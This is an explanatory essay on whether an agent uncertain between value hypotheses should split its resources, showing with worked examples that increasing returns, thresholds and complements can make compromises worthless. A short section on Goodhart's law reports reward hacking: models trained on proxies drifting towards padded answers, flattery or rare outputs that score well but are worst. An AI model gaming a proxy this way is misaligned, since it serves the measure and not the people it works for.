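# When hedging between value hypotheses produces outcomes that none of them values

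## What is hedging across value hypotheses, and why does uncertainty usually favour it?

Hedging across value hypotheses means choosing a course of action that does some good under several rival accounts of what is good, because one does not know which account is right. The problem arises in moral philosophy, for a person torn between ethical theories, and in AI safety, for a machine with incomplete information about what people want. Many writers in both fields expect this uncertainty to make an agent moderate, so that it gives something to each account instead of staking everything on its favourite. Whether uncertainty has this effect depends on how value grows with resources.

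Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. One moral theory she takes seriously implies that the money should buy deworming pills for distant children, and another implies that it should support soup kitchens near her home. The three philosophers' intuition is that Jane should split the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* takes the same view of a donor torn 60/40 between global health and future generations, and adds that many investors divide their savings equally among whatever options they have. The investors' behaviour is evidence that people like to split, but it isn't evidence that splitting is wise.

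Each of Jane's theories is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what is good, written as a function that scores outcomes. Her credence in a hypothesis is the probability she gives it. Suppose this is 0.6 for the theory that favours deworming and 0.4 for the other. Her fortune is a fixed budget, so any dollar she gives to one cause is unavailable for the other. She can hedge by choosing an allocation meant to produce some value under both hypotheses, or bet by giving the whole budget to the cause that one hypothesis favours. The usual way to compare these options is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying an option's score under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis and adding the results.

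Adding scores from different hypotheses only makes sense if they are on a common scale, and choosing that scale is called normalisation. The choice matters because multiplying a hypothesis's scores by ten has the same effect on the decision as multiplying its credence by ten. Philosophers dispute whether rival moral theories share any scale at all. The worked examples below use a scale from 0, when a hypothesis receives none of the budget, to 1, when it receives all of it.

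### Goodhart's law and the hope for a moderate AI

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI developers run into it because they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they value. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that a proxy usually tracks quality early in training, but that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs where superficial features dominate the score. Padded answers and flattery are typical results.

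*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A system can produce two common outputs, each with a probability of 49%, and a rare one with a probability of 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the rare output has in abundance, so it scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a check on ordinary behaviour would be reassuring, but maximising it selects the rare output, which is the worst of the three.

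If the trouble comes from pursuing one wrong target too hard, one remedy is to give the machine more than one target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this in training, using a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. The older and simpler proposal is for the machine to assign credences to value hypotheses and maximise expected value.

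Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave an early illustration in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). He imagines an AI with 1,000 units of effort to invest in 1,005 variables. The AI knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Effort has diminishing returns, with 200 units raising a variable to about 14, the square root of 200. If the AI's goal is the average of the five known variables, it puts 200 units into each and ignores the rest, which is a standard Goodhart failure.

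If the goal is instead the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about, and every variable responds equally well to investment, the best plan puts about 67 units into each known variable and 0.67 into each unknown one. Two-thirds of the budget then goes to variables that each have only a one in ten chance of mattering. Armstrong's own version has a less reassuring result, because it includes some "stiff" variables that need 40 times the investment to reach the same level. The AI puts almost nothing into those, although people probably care about a few of them.

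Caution can also require little sacrifice. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that crosses a grid towards a flag and loses one point per turn. If the only other penalty is for running over a baby, the robot spares the baby and smashes the vases. If it instead assumes that each unfamiliar object has a one in six chance of carrying a ten-point penalty, it takes a longer route that crushes only two of them, for an expected score of about −12.3. At one in three, it risks only one object. A detour of a few turns protects the robot against many hypotheses at once, so it doesn't have to divide resources among them. Moderation is harder to achieve when the hypotheses compete for the same budget, as Jane's do.

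### The standard case

Suppose that hypothesis A has credence 0.6, hypothesis B has credence 0.4, and the budget is 1. Each hypothesis scores an allocation by the square root of the resources it receives. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before: the first quarter of the budget already yields half the possible score. If A receives x and B receives the rest, the expected value is

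0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little of the budget from one side to the other gains nothing, so the marginal values are equal: 0.6/(2√x) = 0.4/(2√(1 − x)). Rearranging gives x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so A's share, x, is about 0.69 and B's is about 0.31. The expected value is about 0.72, compared with 0.60 if A gets the whole budget.

Hedging improves the worst case more than the average. Under the best split, A's score is 0.83 and B's is 0.55. If Jane instead bets everything on A and B turns out to be right, she achieves nothing.

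With linear value, where every unit adds as much as the last, the expected value becomes 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. This is highest at x = 1, so the whole budget goes to the likelier hypothesis, and every dollar spent on hedging lowers the expected value.

| Share to A | Share to B | Expected value, square root | Expected value, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
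| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the square-root column, any split between an even one and the optimal one does nearly as well as the optimal one, so an agent whose credences are somewhat wrong loses little.

Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the linear calculation to Jane. Her first theory, with credence 0.6, values a dollar for deworming at five times a dollar for soup kitchens, and her second theory reverses the ratio. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, so she maximises it by giving everything to deworming. They count this against the expected-value rule because it conflicts with the intuition that she should split her money. A defender of the rule could answer that we have this intuition because most returns in the real world do diminish.

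The best split depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the best split is 0.6 to 0.4, matching the credences. If value is resources raised to the power 0.9, returns still diminish, but the best split is about 0.98 to 0.02, and its expected value is only about 0.001 higher than that of betting everything on the more probable hypothesis.

For hedging to be the better choice, returns also have to diminish within the agent's own budget. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small donor should almost always support one charity. However curved the value function is over the whole range of possible spending, a short enough stretch is close to a straight line. Suppose a cause has square-root returns and already has 100 units of funding. One more unit adds 0.0499 to its score and half a unit adds 0.0250, so half the gift buys about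 half the gain. A donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two such causes should therefore bet the whole unit on the first. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same case for a donor who wants to do the most expected good. It notes that very large gifts, and gifts to very small charities, are exceptions because they run into diminishing returns themselves. An AI system that controlled a large share of the world's resources would be like the very large donor.

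### Armstrong's robot

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) compares the linear and diminishing cases using a robot that moves along a row of three squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square in either direction or stay put. One reward function gives it a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right square. The centre square earns nothing under either function. The robot has a credence of 50.1% in the left-hand function and 49.9% in the right-hand one, and no way of learning more.

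The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, because a turn on the left has an expected value of 0.501 points and a turn on the right 0.499. Alternating scores less, though it looks fairer, because the robot spends turns on the centre square. In the four-turn circuit left, centre, right, centre, only one turn scores under each function, so the robot averages 0.25 points a turn. Longer stays at each end waste fewer turns, but the average can never rise above 0.5.

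Armstrong argues that following the likelier function is fair, even though it seems wrong for a gap of 0.2 percentage points to make one hypothesis irrelevant. Someone who cares only about the right-hand reward would choose this rule if they had to decide before anyone knew which function would be likelier. It gives them an even chance of a full point per turn, worth 0.5 on average, while alternating gives a certain 0.25. They would object to the rule only after seeing the credences.

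The argument depends on that even chance. Armstrong accepts that it fails if the true hypothesis tends to get low credence, which he thinks is usual in AI because simple proxies look more probable than a complicated truth.

In the second version, once the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) points instead of 1. With natural logarithms, it earns 0.30 points after ten turns, 0.13 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong also adds a discount, so that later points count for a little less. Without the discount there would be no best policy, because the ideal would be to spend infinitely many turns on one square and then infinitely many on the other.

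Now the best policy visits both squares infinitely often, for any discount and any nonzero credences. The reward on the occupied square keeps falling towards zero while the reward on the other stays the same, so eventually crossing the centre is worth the lost turn.

Mild curvature rules out permanent neglect of either square, but "infinitely often" still allows waits longer than any real agent will last. For a robot with 99% credence in the left-hand function, a first turn on the right is worth 0.01 points, and each turn on the left is worth more than that for over 10⁴² turns.

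### What the case for moderation assumes

Armstrong describes the difference between such cases using the Pareto boundary, the set of options at which no hypothesis's score can rise without another's falling. Plotting A's score against B's gives a quarter circle in the square-root example and a straight line when value is linear. On the quarter circle, a small change in credence moves the best point a little. If A's credence drops from 0.51 to 0.49, its share of the budget drops from 0.52 to 0.48. On the straight line, the same change moves the whole budget from A to B.

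The available options also matter, because even an agent with linear rewards can end up moderate if a good compromise exists. Armstrong adds a square to the robot's world that gives 0.7 points under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Both rewards are still linear, but the square's expected reward is 0.60 points a turn, so the robot settles there.

An agent that is uncertain between value hypotheses will not necessarily act on all of them. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) points out that a credence sets the rate at which an agent trades one hypothesis off against another, but does not reserve a share of the resources for each. An AI with 50% credence in the value of paperclips and 50% in the value of staples has no particular reason to make both. If an object that serves as both is too inefficient, the AI will fill the universe with whichever of the two takes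 fewer resources to make. Demski first estimated that a hypothesis needs a credence above one half to be sure of any consideration. Armstrong replied that this holds only if value is roughly linear in resources, and Demski agreed that the answer depends on further assumptions.

Armstrong lists four assumptions. The agent must maximise the credence-weighted mix of hypotheses rather than only the likeliest one. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates, with no penalty on its credence. The scores must be normalised. If the true values have diminishing returns, the agent's hypotheses must include that fact. Armstrong is confident that human values do have diminishing returns, and suggests that people fear Goodhart outcomes because they tacitly know their values are not linear. In Armstrong's example, a universe with twice the friendship and no fun is no substitute for one with both. The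 example may also reflect a separate possibility, that fun and friendship are worth little without each other.

The case for moderation depends on every serious hypothesis having diminishing returns that are strong enough to show within the agent's budget. Where returns diminish, an even blend of two allocations scores at least as well as the average of the two. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, all-to-A and all-to-B average 0.5 under either hypothesis, while the even split scores 0.71 under both. When every hypothesis has diminishing returns, splitting the budget evenly is at least as good under each of them as tossing a coin for the whole budget. The guarantee fails if even one hypothesis has increasing returns, where each further unit adds more than the last, or a threshold below which resources achieve nothing.

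## What happens when hypotheses have increasing returns or thresholds?

Increasing returns reverse the comparison, so tossing a coin for the whole budget does better than splitting it. Suppose value grows with the square of resources, so that half the budget produces a quarter of the full score of 1. An even split between Jane's two causes then scores 0.25 under either moral theory, while a coin toss for her whole fortune scores 0.5 on average under either. If each theory gives no value to spending below a threshold, and that threshold is more than half her fortune, the even split scores zero under both.

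### How resources turn into value

A value hypothesis can have increasing returns for two reasons. Resources may produce goods at an increasing rate, as when a soup kitchen needs a building and a cook before it can serve any meals. Or the goods may be worth more per unit in larger quantities, as when a theory assigns little value to a small nature reserve and a great deal to a large one. Whether to hedge depends on the overall relationship between resources and value, which combines both effects. Even when neither reason applies, a compromise can fail if it involves goods that are worth little without each other.

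*Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) illustrates this with a saying attributed to Bruce Lee, that a man who has practised one kick ten thousand times should be feared more than one who has practised ten thousand kicks once. In one of Rao's models, x hours of practice on a kick produce a skill of x^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so learning has diminishing returns. The fighter's effectiveness depends on the sum of these skills, each raised to a power p. A high p means excellence in a few kicks counts for more than competence in many.

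Practice on one kick therefore contributes x^(αp), so the best schedule depends only on the product αp. The fighter should practise every kick equally if αp is below 1 and a single kick if it is above 1, while all schedules tie if it is exactly 1. If skill grows with the square root of practice, the best schedule changes at p = 2. The same arithmetic applies to value hypotheses. If goods grow with the square root of resources and value grows with the cube of goods, value grows with resources to the power 1.5, so betting on one hypothesis is best even though production has diminishing returns.

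Increasing returns in production can likewise outweigh diminishing returns in valuation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that divides a resource between two people. Its reward function favours equality, because an extra choice adds more to the reward when it goes to the person with fewer choices. If the resource yields choices at a constant or diminishing rate, the robot divides it evenly. If the number of binary choices a person has is the square of their share, the robot gives everything to one person. Adding a small logarithmic term, which makes the first few units very valuable, changes the best division to about 14% for one person and 86% for the other. The paper's appendix also contains a more detailed model in which the curve is neither concave nor convex and an even split is still best, so hedging isn't always ruled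 out when returns depart from diminishing.

Fixed costs are probably the most familiar source of increasing returns. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, a biology paper, considers resources divided among n males, each of whom uses up a "packaging cost" d before yielding any return. If each further unit returns a, the total return on x units is a(x − nd). Each extra male uses up another d, so the total is highest when one male receives everything.

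If Jane's theories have diminishing returns and her causes have fixed costs, whether she should hedge depends on the size of those costs. Suppose each cause uses up a share d of her fortune before it achieves anything, and value then grows with the square root of what remains, scaled so that spending the whole fortune on one cause still scores 1. Betting on the likelier theory has an expected value of 0.60 whatever the fixed cost, so she should hedge only if the best split yields more than that, which it does when d is below about 24%. For example, the best split yields 0.68 if d is 10% and 0.55 if d is 30%.

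### Increasing returns

Take again the two hypotheses A and B, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and let each score the square of its share of the budget. If A receives x, the expected value is

0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)².

| Share to A | Score under A | Score under B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
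| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Spending the whole budget on A yields 0.60, while splitting it evenly yields 0.25. Spending it all on the less likely hypothesis is still better than any split that gives A less than 80%.

The method that found the best split in the square-root case finds the worst one here. Setting the derivative, 1.2x − 0.8(1 − x), to zero gives x = 0.4, where the expected value is only 0.24. This point is a minimum because the second derivative is positive (2). It gives the larger share to the less likely hypothesis because returns rise with scale, so marginal values are equal only if that hypothesis has more resources to compensate for its lower credence.

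Betting is best for any pair of hypotheses with increasing returns, if each scores 0 with nothing and 1 with the whole budget. Increasing returns make the score curve convex, so it lies below the straight line between those two points, and a share x of the budget scores less than x. Any split therefore has an expected value below 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is at most 0.6. Rao proves a similar result for identical skills. Moving all the practice from one kick to another always increases the total, so merging kicks two at a time ends with a single kick.

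Splitting does worse relative to betting on one hypothesis as the number of hypotheses grows. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, and the value under each is x^a, where x is its share of the budget. An even split gives each hypothesis 1/N of the budget, so the expected value is N^(−a). Betting on one yields 1/N. With a = 2 and ten hypotheses, the split yields 0.01 and the bet 0.1. With a hundred hypotheses, the figures are 0.0001 and 0.01. Even slightly increasing returns matter when there are enough hypotheses. With a = 1.1 and a thousand hypotheses, the split yields half as much as the bet in expectation, although the bet fails 999 times in a thousand.

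If one hypothesis has increasing returns and the other has diminishing returns, a little hedging is still optimal. Suppose A's score is the square of its share of the budget and B's is the square root of its share. The best plan gives about 97% of the budget to A and 3% to B, for an expected value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for an even split. The 3% share raises B's score from 0 to 0.17, because the first units add the most to it, and lowers A's score by only 0.06.

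### Thresholds

A threshold is an extreme case of increasing returns. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives the examples of bandwidth for a video call, which is nearly useless below a certain rate, and votes in a first-past-the-post election.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and considers four hypotheses, each of which scores 1 if its funding reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

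| Hypothesis | Credence | Threshold | Even split | Proportional split | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The even split leaves all four hypotheses below their thresholds, and so does a split in proportion to credence. Both use the whole budget and achieve nothing, whichever hypothesis is true. The agent can meet the threshold for A alone, for an expected value of 0.40, or for any two of the others. The best choice is B and C, which together require 0.9 and have a combined credence of 0.50, even though A, the most likely hypothesis, then receives nothing.

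Choosing whom to fund in this way is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must decide which whole items to carry under a weight limit. Rao shows that the two problems have the same optimal value. The credences correspond to the worth of the items and the thresholds to their weights, and money short of a threshold or beyond it adds nothing.

For four hypotheses, an agent can check all 16 combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* (Srivastava and Bullo, 2011) describes a standard shortcut, which ranks the items by value per unit of resources used and takes them in order until one doesn't fit. It then keeps either the items taken so far or the one that didn't fit, whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half the best possible value. In the example, B ranks highest, A comes next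 and doesn't fit, and the rule picks A alone because 0.40 is more than 0.32. The agent gives up a fifth of the available value.

Thresholds put demanding hypotheses at a disadvantage. Rao found that when all the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent should satisfy as many as it can, starting with those that require the smallest commitment. A hypothesis that requires a large commitment then comes last however good the case for it, much as Armstrong's AI neglected the stiff variables. Putting all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, since the four hypotheses in the table already use such a scale.

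Much depends on whether partial progress really is worthless. Suppose instead that, for each of the same four hypotheses, value rises linearly with funding up to the threshold and then stays flat, which is a case of diminishing returns. A then scores 0.5 with funding of 0.4. The even split now yields 0.48 and the proportional split 0.52, while the best plan, which gives half the budget to B and half to A, yields 0.57. The thresholds haven't changed, so the proportional split yields 0.52 instead of zero entirely because partial progress now has value.

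### S-shaped value

Many activities have increasing returns at a small scale and diminishing returns at a large one, which gives an S-shaped curve. *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) gives vaccination, research and advertising as examples. The first few vaccinations in a town barely slow a disease, because so many people can still spread it. Further vaccinations protect the town as a whole, and the last few add little. The paper also cites data on 4,274 lines of business in which the probability of obtaining a patent follows an S-shaped curve as research spending rises.

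With a small budget, S-shaped value favors giving everything to one hypothesis, as increasing returns do. A hypothesis's average value per unit is its score divided by the resources it receives. On a typical S-curve, this average rises to a peak and then falls. If the budget is too small to reach the peak for any hypothesis, each hypothesis's average is higher with the whole budget than with part of it. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that the entire budget should go to the project with the highest benefit at that budget. For an agent choosing between value hypotheses, the benefit is the score multiplied by the credence.

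With a larger budget the agent may fund several hypotheses, but at most one of them can be in the convex part of its curve, where returns are still increasing. To prove this, suppose that an optimal plan funds two hypotheses, i and j, and that both are in their convex parts. Let their credences be cᵢ and cⱼ and their score functions gᵢ and gⱼ. Moving a small amount ε from j to i changes the expected value by approximately

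ε(cᵢgᵢ′ − cⱼgⱼ′) + ½ε²(cᵢgᵢ″ + cⱼgⱼ″).

The first bracket must be zero, since otherwise a small transfer in one direction or the other would improve the plan. That leaves the second term, which is positive because both second derivatives are positive in the convex parts. A small transfer in either direction therefore increases the expected value, so the plan wasn't optimal.

One funded hypothesis can remain in its convex part if the other's returns are diminishing fast enough to make the second bracket negative or zero. Srivastava and Bullo overlook this when they state that every funded item must be past the convex part. Bobtcheff and colleagues give a counterexample with two identical projects, each with the benefit x²/(x² + 2(1 − x)²), where the curve stops being convex at about 0.61. One unit of funding earns a project the full benefit of 1. If the budget is 1.1, the best plan is to put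 about 0.95 into one project and 0.15 into the other, for a total benefit of 1.01, compared with 0.86 for an even split. The project with 0.15 is well inside its convex part, but it receives little more than the 0.1 that would remain if the other were fully funded, so the exception gives little support for moderation.

For equally likely hypotheses with the same S-curve, the best plan is often to fund a few equally and give the rest nothing. Rao calculates how many to fund by finding the share of the budget at which average value, meaning value per unit of funding, peaks. Suppose there are ten such hypotheses, and each scores (1 − e^(−βx))² when it receives a share x of the budget. This function has increasing returns at first and later levels off. If β is about 5.03, average value peaks at a quarter of the budget, so the best plan funds four hypotheses equally. Its expected value is 0.20,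 compared with 0.16 for funding all ten equally and 0.10 for funding only one.

When the curves differ, a small increase in the budget can leave a project with no funding. Bobtcheff and colleagues calculate the best way to divide a budget between a small project and a larger one that needs twice the investment and yields 1.8 times the benefit. With a budget below 1.13, the small project receives everything. As the budget rises further, money shifts to the larger project, and between 1.24 and 1.63 the small project receives nothing. Above 1.63 it is funded again. Similarly, an agent that became richer could abandon a value hypothesis it had been serving, even if its credences stayed the same.

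The problem has a long history in operations research, the study of how organisations should allocate resources. In 1974 the economist William Ginsberg analysed a firm with several plants that each have increasing and then decreasing returns. Bobtcheff and colleagues report that he found that a firm with identical plants usually shares its budget among more of them as the budget grows. In *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* (2009), Agrali and Geunes proved that allocating a budget across S-curves is NP-hard in general. They also gave an algorithm that is practical when the budget comes in whole units and there aren't too many of them.

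Udell and Boyd give a reason to think the difficulty is often manageable. They replace each S-curve with a concave curve that lies on or above it, then solve the easier problem. If the only constraint is a single budget, the loss from this approximation is no more than the largest gap between any one curve and its replacement. With a hundred hypotheses of credence 0.01 each, the loss is at most 0.01. The method can do much worse when credences are large, as with the four threshold hypotheses. Their concave replacements are the curves on which partial progress counts, so the approximation splits the budget equally between A and B. B reaches its threshold but A doesn't, so the agent achieves 0.32 instead of 0.50.

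### The shape of the Pareto boundary

Increasing returns add a third kind of Pareto boundary to Armstrong's rounded and flat ones. With squared value, the graph of A's score against B's curves towards the origin and passes through (0.25, 0.25).

Thresholds can remove the middle of the boundary. If A and B each need 60% of the budget, the only possible results are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). An even split results in (0, 0), as does any other split that gives each of them less than 60%.

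On this graph, all the points with the same expected value lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences. The agent maximises expected value by choosing a possible result on the line farthest out. That result is usually somewhere in the middle of the rounded boundary, but it is at an end of the flat one unless the lines are parallel to that boundary. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through this exception: with equal weights every point on a flat boundary ties, and with any other weights the maximum is at an end.

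On the inward-bending boundary, the last contact is always at an end. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point "unsupported" if no choice of weights makes it the best, and every compromise on such a boundary is unsupported. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tested this by varying the weights across an inward-bending boundary. The weighted sum selected only the two ends and switched abruptly from one to the other. (Engineers call this shape a concave front, which is confusing, since convex value functions produce it.)

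The flat and inward-bending boundaries both lead to extreme choices, but they differ in how much expected value a compromise loses. When A and B are equally likely, a compromise on the flat boundary has the same expected value as either end. On the inward-bending boundary for squared value, the even split has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.50 at either end.

A compromise that scores s under both hypotheses has a higher expected value than betting on the more likely hypothesis if s is greater than the credence in that hypothesis. This is because the compromise has an expected value of s whatever the credences are, while the bet has an expected value equal to the credence. With a credence of 0.6 in A, the even split is better than betting on A for square-root value, where s is 0.71, but worse for linear value (0.50) and squared value (0.25).

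Lotteries strengthen the case against compromise on an inward-bending boundary. A lottery that gives the whole budget to A with probability x, and otherwise gives it to B, has an average score of x under A and 1 − x under B. Splitting the budget in the same proportions scores x² under A and (1 − x)² under B, which is lower in both cases. Before the draw, someone who cared only about A and someone who cared only about B would both prefer the lottery if they wanted the highest average score.

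With squared value, a very cautious agent might reasonably choose the even split, because it guarantees a score of 0.25 under whichever hypothesis is true, and no lottery between the two ends can guarantee more than zero. This reason doesn't apply when the split falls below every threshold, because the split then guarantees only zero.

### What a well-informed maximiser does

An agent that maximises expected value and knows how value depends on spending under each hypothesis will never choose a split that is worth zero under all of them. If the whole budget is enough to give the most likely hypothesis a full score, spending it all on that hypothesis has an expected value equal to the agent's credence in it. The agent will reject any plan worth less than that, which is 0.40 in the four-hypothesis example. The worthless compromise therefore requires another explanation, such as a decision rule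 that reserves a share of the budget for each hypothesis.

The agent avoids the worthless compromise by becoming extreme, which will disappoint anyone who hoped that uncertainty would make it moderate. In the four-hypothesis example, the best plan has a 50% chance of achieving nothing of value. With ten equally likely hypotheses and squared value, the best plan is to bet on one and ignore nine others that the agent takes seriously, which leaves a 90% chance that the true hypothesis scores zero. Splitting the budget equally would give the true hypothesis a score of only 0.01, so the agent can't be moderate without achieving almost nothing.

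A maximiser can still end up with the worthless split if it is wrong about the shapes of the value functions. Suppose it believes the four hypotheses have square-root value when they actually have the thresholds in the table. It will divide the budget in proportion to the squares of the credences, giving about 0.52 to A, 0.34 to B, 0.11 to C and 0.03 to D. It expects to achieve a value of 0.55 but achieves zero, because none of the hypotheses reaches its threshold.

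The opposite mistake loses less value here. If the agent believes the hypotheses have thresholds when they really have square-root value, it will give 0.5 to B and 0.4 to C, and achieve a value of 0.34 when it could have achieved 0.55. It loses about two-fifths of the available value instead of all of it.

An agent that knows the shapes can also go wrong by considering only small changes to its current split. Suppose value is squared, the credences in A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent starts by giving A 39% of the budget. Each small improvement moves money from A to B, until B has everything and the expected value is 0.40. If A had started with 41%, the same search would have reached an expected value of 0.60. In the four-hypothesis example, an agent that starts from the even split finds no small improvement, because even D, the closest to its threshold, needs another 0.05 before anything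 changes. Udell and Boyd warn that the quality of solutions from local searches of this kind is generally unknown.

More often, an agent will know that a hypothesis has a threshold but not where it is. The expected score for a given level of funding is the probability that the threshold is no higher than that level. Bobtcheff and colleagues make the same point about emergency medical units that a government must build before it knows how many patients there will be. If the agent thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the whole budget, a share x has a probability x of being enough. The expected score is then linear, so the agent gives the whole budget to the more likely hypothesis. If its beliefs about the threshold have a single peak somewhere in the middle, the expected score is S-shaped.

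If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, the expected score has diminishing returns, and hedging is worthwhile again. Suppose the probability density is highest at a threshold of zero and falls linearly to zero at a threshold equal to the whole budget. A share x of the budget is then enough with probability 2x − x². With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the best plan gives A 60% of the budget and B 40%. A then has an 84% chance of reaching its threshold and B a 64% chance, for an expected value of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for betting everything on A.

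## When do values that need several things at once make a compromise worthless?

Armstrong's universe with twice the friendship and no fun is a bad bargain if the two goods are complements, which are worth more together than apart. Perfect complements, like a left shoe and a right one, are worth nothing unless all of them are present. A compromise can still preserve some value under a hypothesis that involves perfect complements if it provides fewer complete sets, just as someone who halves their spending on shoes can buy half as many pairs.

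### Why perfect complements alone don't defeat hedging

Economists represent perfect complements with a Leontief function, in which the score equals the amount of the scarcest ingredient, min(x₁, ..., xₘ). Ten left shoes and six right shoes make six pairs. Five left shoes and three right shoes make three pairs, so halving every ingredient only halves the score. As long as the agent keeps the ingredients in the right proportions, the score is linear in total resources.

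The function is also concave, so an even blend of two allocations never scores less than the average of their scores. Each allocation's score is the amount of its scarcest ingredient, so it has at least that much of every ingredient. The blend averages the two amounts of each ingredient, so every amount in it, including the smallest, is at least the average of the two scores. The blend can also score much higher than that average. For example, ten left shoes alone score 0, and so do ten right shoes alone, but an even blend of the two makes five pairs.

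Suppose hypothesis A scores an outcome as min(x₁, x₂), hypothesis B scores it as min(x₃, x₄), and the agent has a budget of 1 to spend on the four ingredients. If it spends a share s on A's two ingredients, it gets s/2 of each, so the outcome scores s/2 under A and (1 − s)/2 under B. This is the linear case again, so hedging doesn't lower the expected score if the two hypotheses are equally likely.

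Hedging becomes the better choice if the hypotheses share an ingredient. Suppose A scores min(x₁, x₂) and B scores min(x₂, x₃), each with a credence of one half. An agent that bets on A spends half the budget on each of the first two ingredients and scores 1/2 under A and 0 under B, for an expected value of 1/4. Equal amounts of all three ingredients score 1/3 under both hypotheses, because the second ingredient serves both and the agent buys three ingredients instead of four. The expected value of betting on A is half the credence in A, so the bet beats the hedge only when that credence is above two-thirds.

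### Missing ingredients and minimum amounts

An agent can still ruin a compromise by leaving out an ingredient. In the earlier example with four separate ingredients, if the agent spends half its budget on x₁ and half on x₃, each hypothesis gets only one of the things it requires, and both score zero. Spending a quarter of the same budget on each ingredient scores 1/4 under both. A negotiator who settles a dispute by granting each side its most important demand risks the same failure as the agent who funds only x₁ and x₃.

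If fun is indispensable but none of the agent's hypotheses includes it, betting on one hypothesis fails as surely as splitting between them, so hedging isn't the cause of the omission. The fragility-of-value thesis, which holds that a future lacking one component of human values could be nearly worthless, is a warning about omissions of this kind.

Hedging can protect an agent when one of its value hypotheses needs several goods at once. Suppose that only friendship matters under A, that friendship and fun are perfect complements under B, and that each hypothesis scores 1 at its best. If the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, spending its whole budget on friendship has an expected value of 0.60. Spending half on each good scores 0.5 under A and 1 under B, for an expected value of 0.70. The agent should therefore spend some of its budget on fun, even though it thinks fun probably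 has no value.

Minimum amounts cause more trouble, because they add up. Suppose a hypothesis requires five ingredients and scores nothing until each one has 12% of the budget. Each requirement looks modest, but together they form a threshold of 60%. An even split between two such hypotheses leaves 10% for each ingredient, and both hypotheses score zero. (If two of the five ingredients are common to both hypotheses, the agent has to meet eight minimums instead of ten. These take up 96% of the budget, so it can satisfy both.)

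Uncertainty about the minimums helps hedging less here than it did with a single threshold. When one threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the whole budget, the expected score rose in proportion to the share of the budget spent. Now suppose each of five ingredients has a minimum that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a fifth of the budget, independently of the others. Half the budget, split evenly, gives each ingredient a one in two chance of meeting its minimum, but the chance that all five do is only one in 32.

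In general, a share x of the budget succeeds with probability x⁵, so each equal increase in the share raises the chance of success by more than the last. Splitting the budget can still do worse than a coin toss for all of it when low minimums are more likely than high ones, as in the earlier case where hedging paid off. With the same falling density, half the budget has a 75% chance of meeting one minimum but only a 24% chance of meeting all five, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

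### When losses multiply

Increasing returns also arise when a hypothesis treats value as a product of factors, as some models of the value of the future do. If each of m factors is at half its full level, the product is 2^(−m) of its full value. That is 25% for two factors, about 3% for five and about 0.1% for ten.

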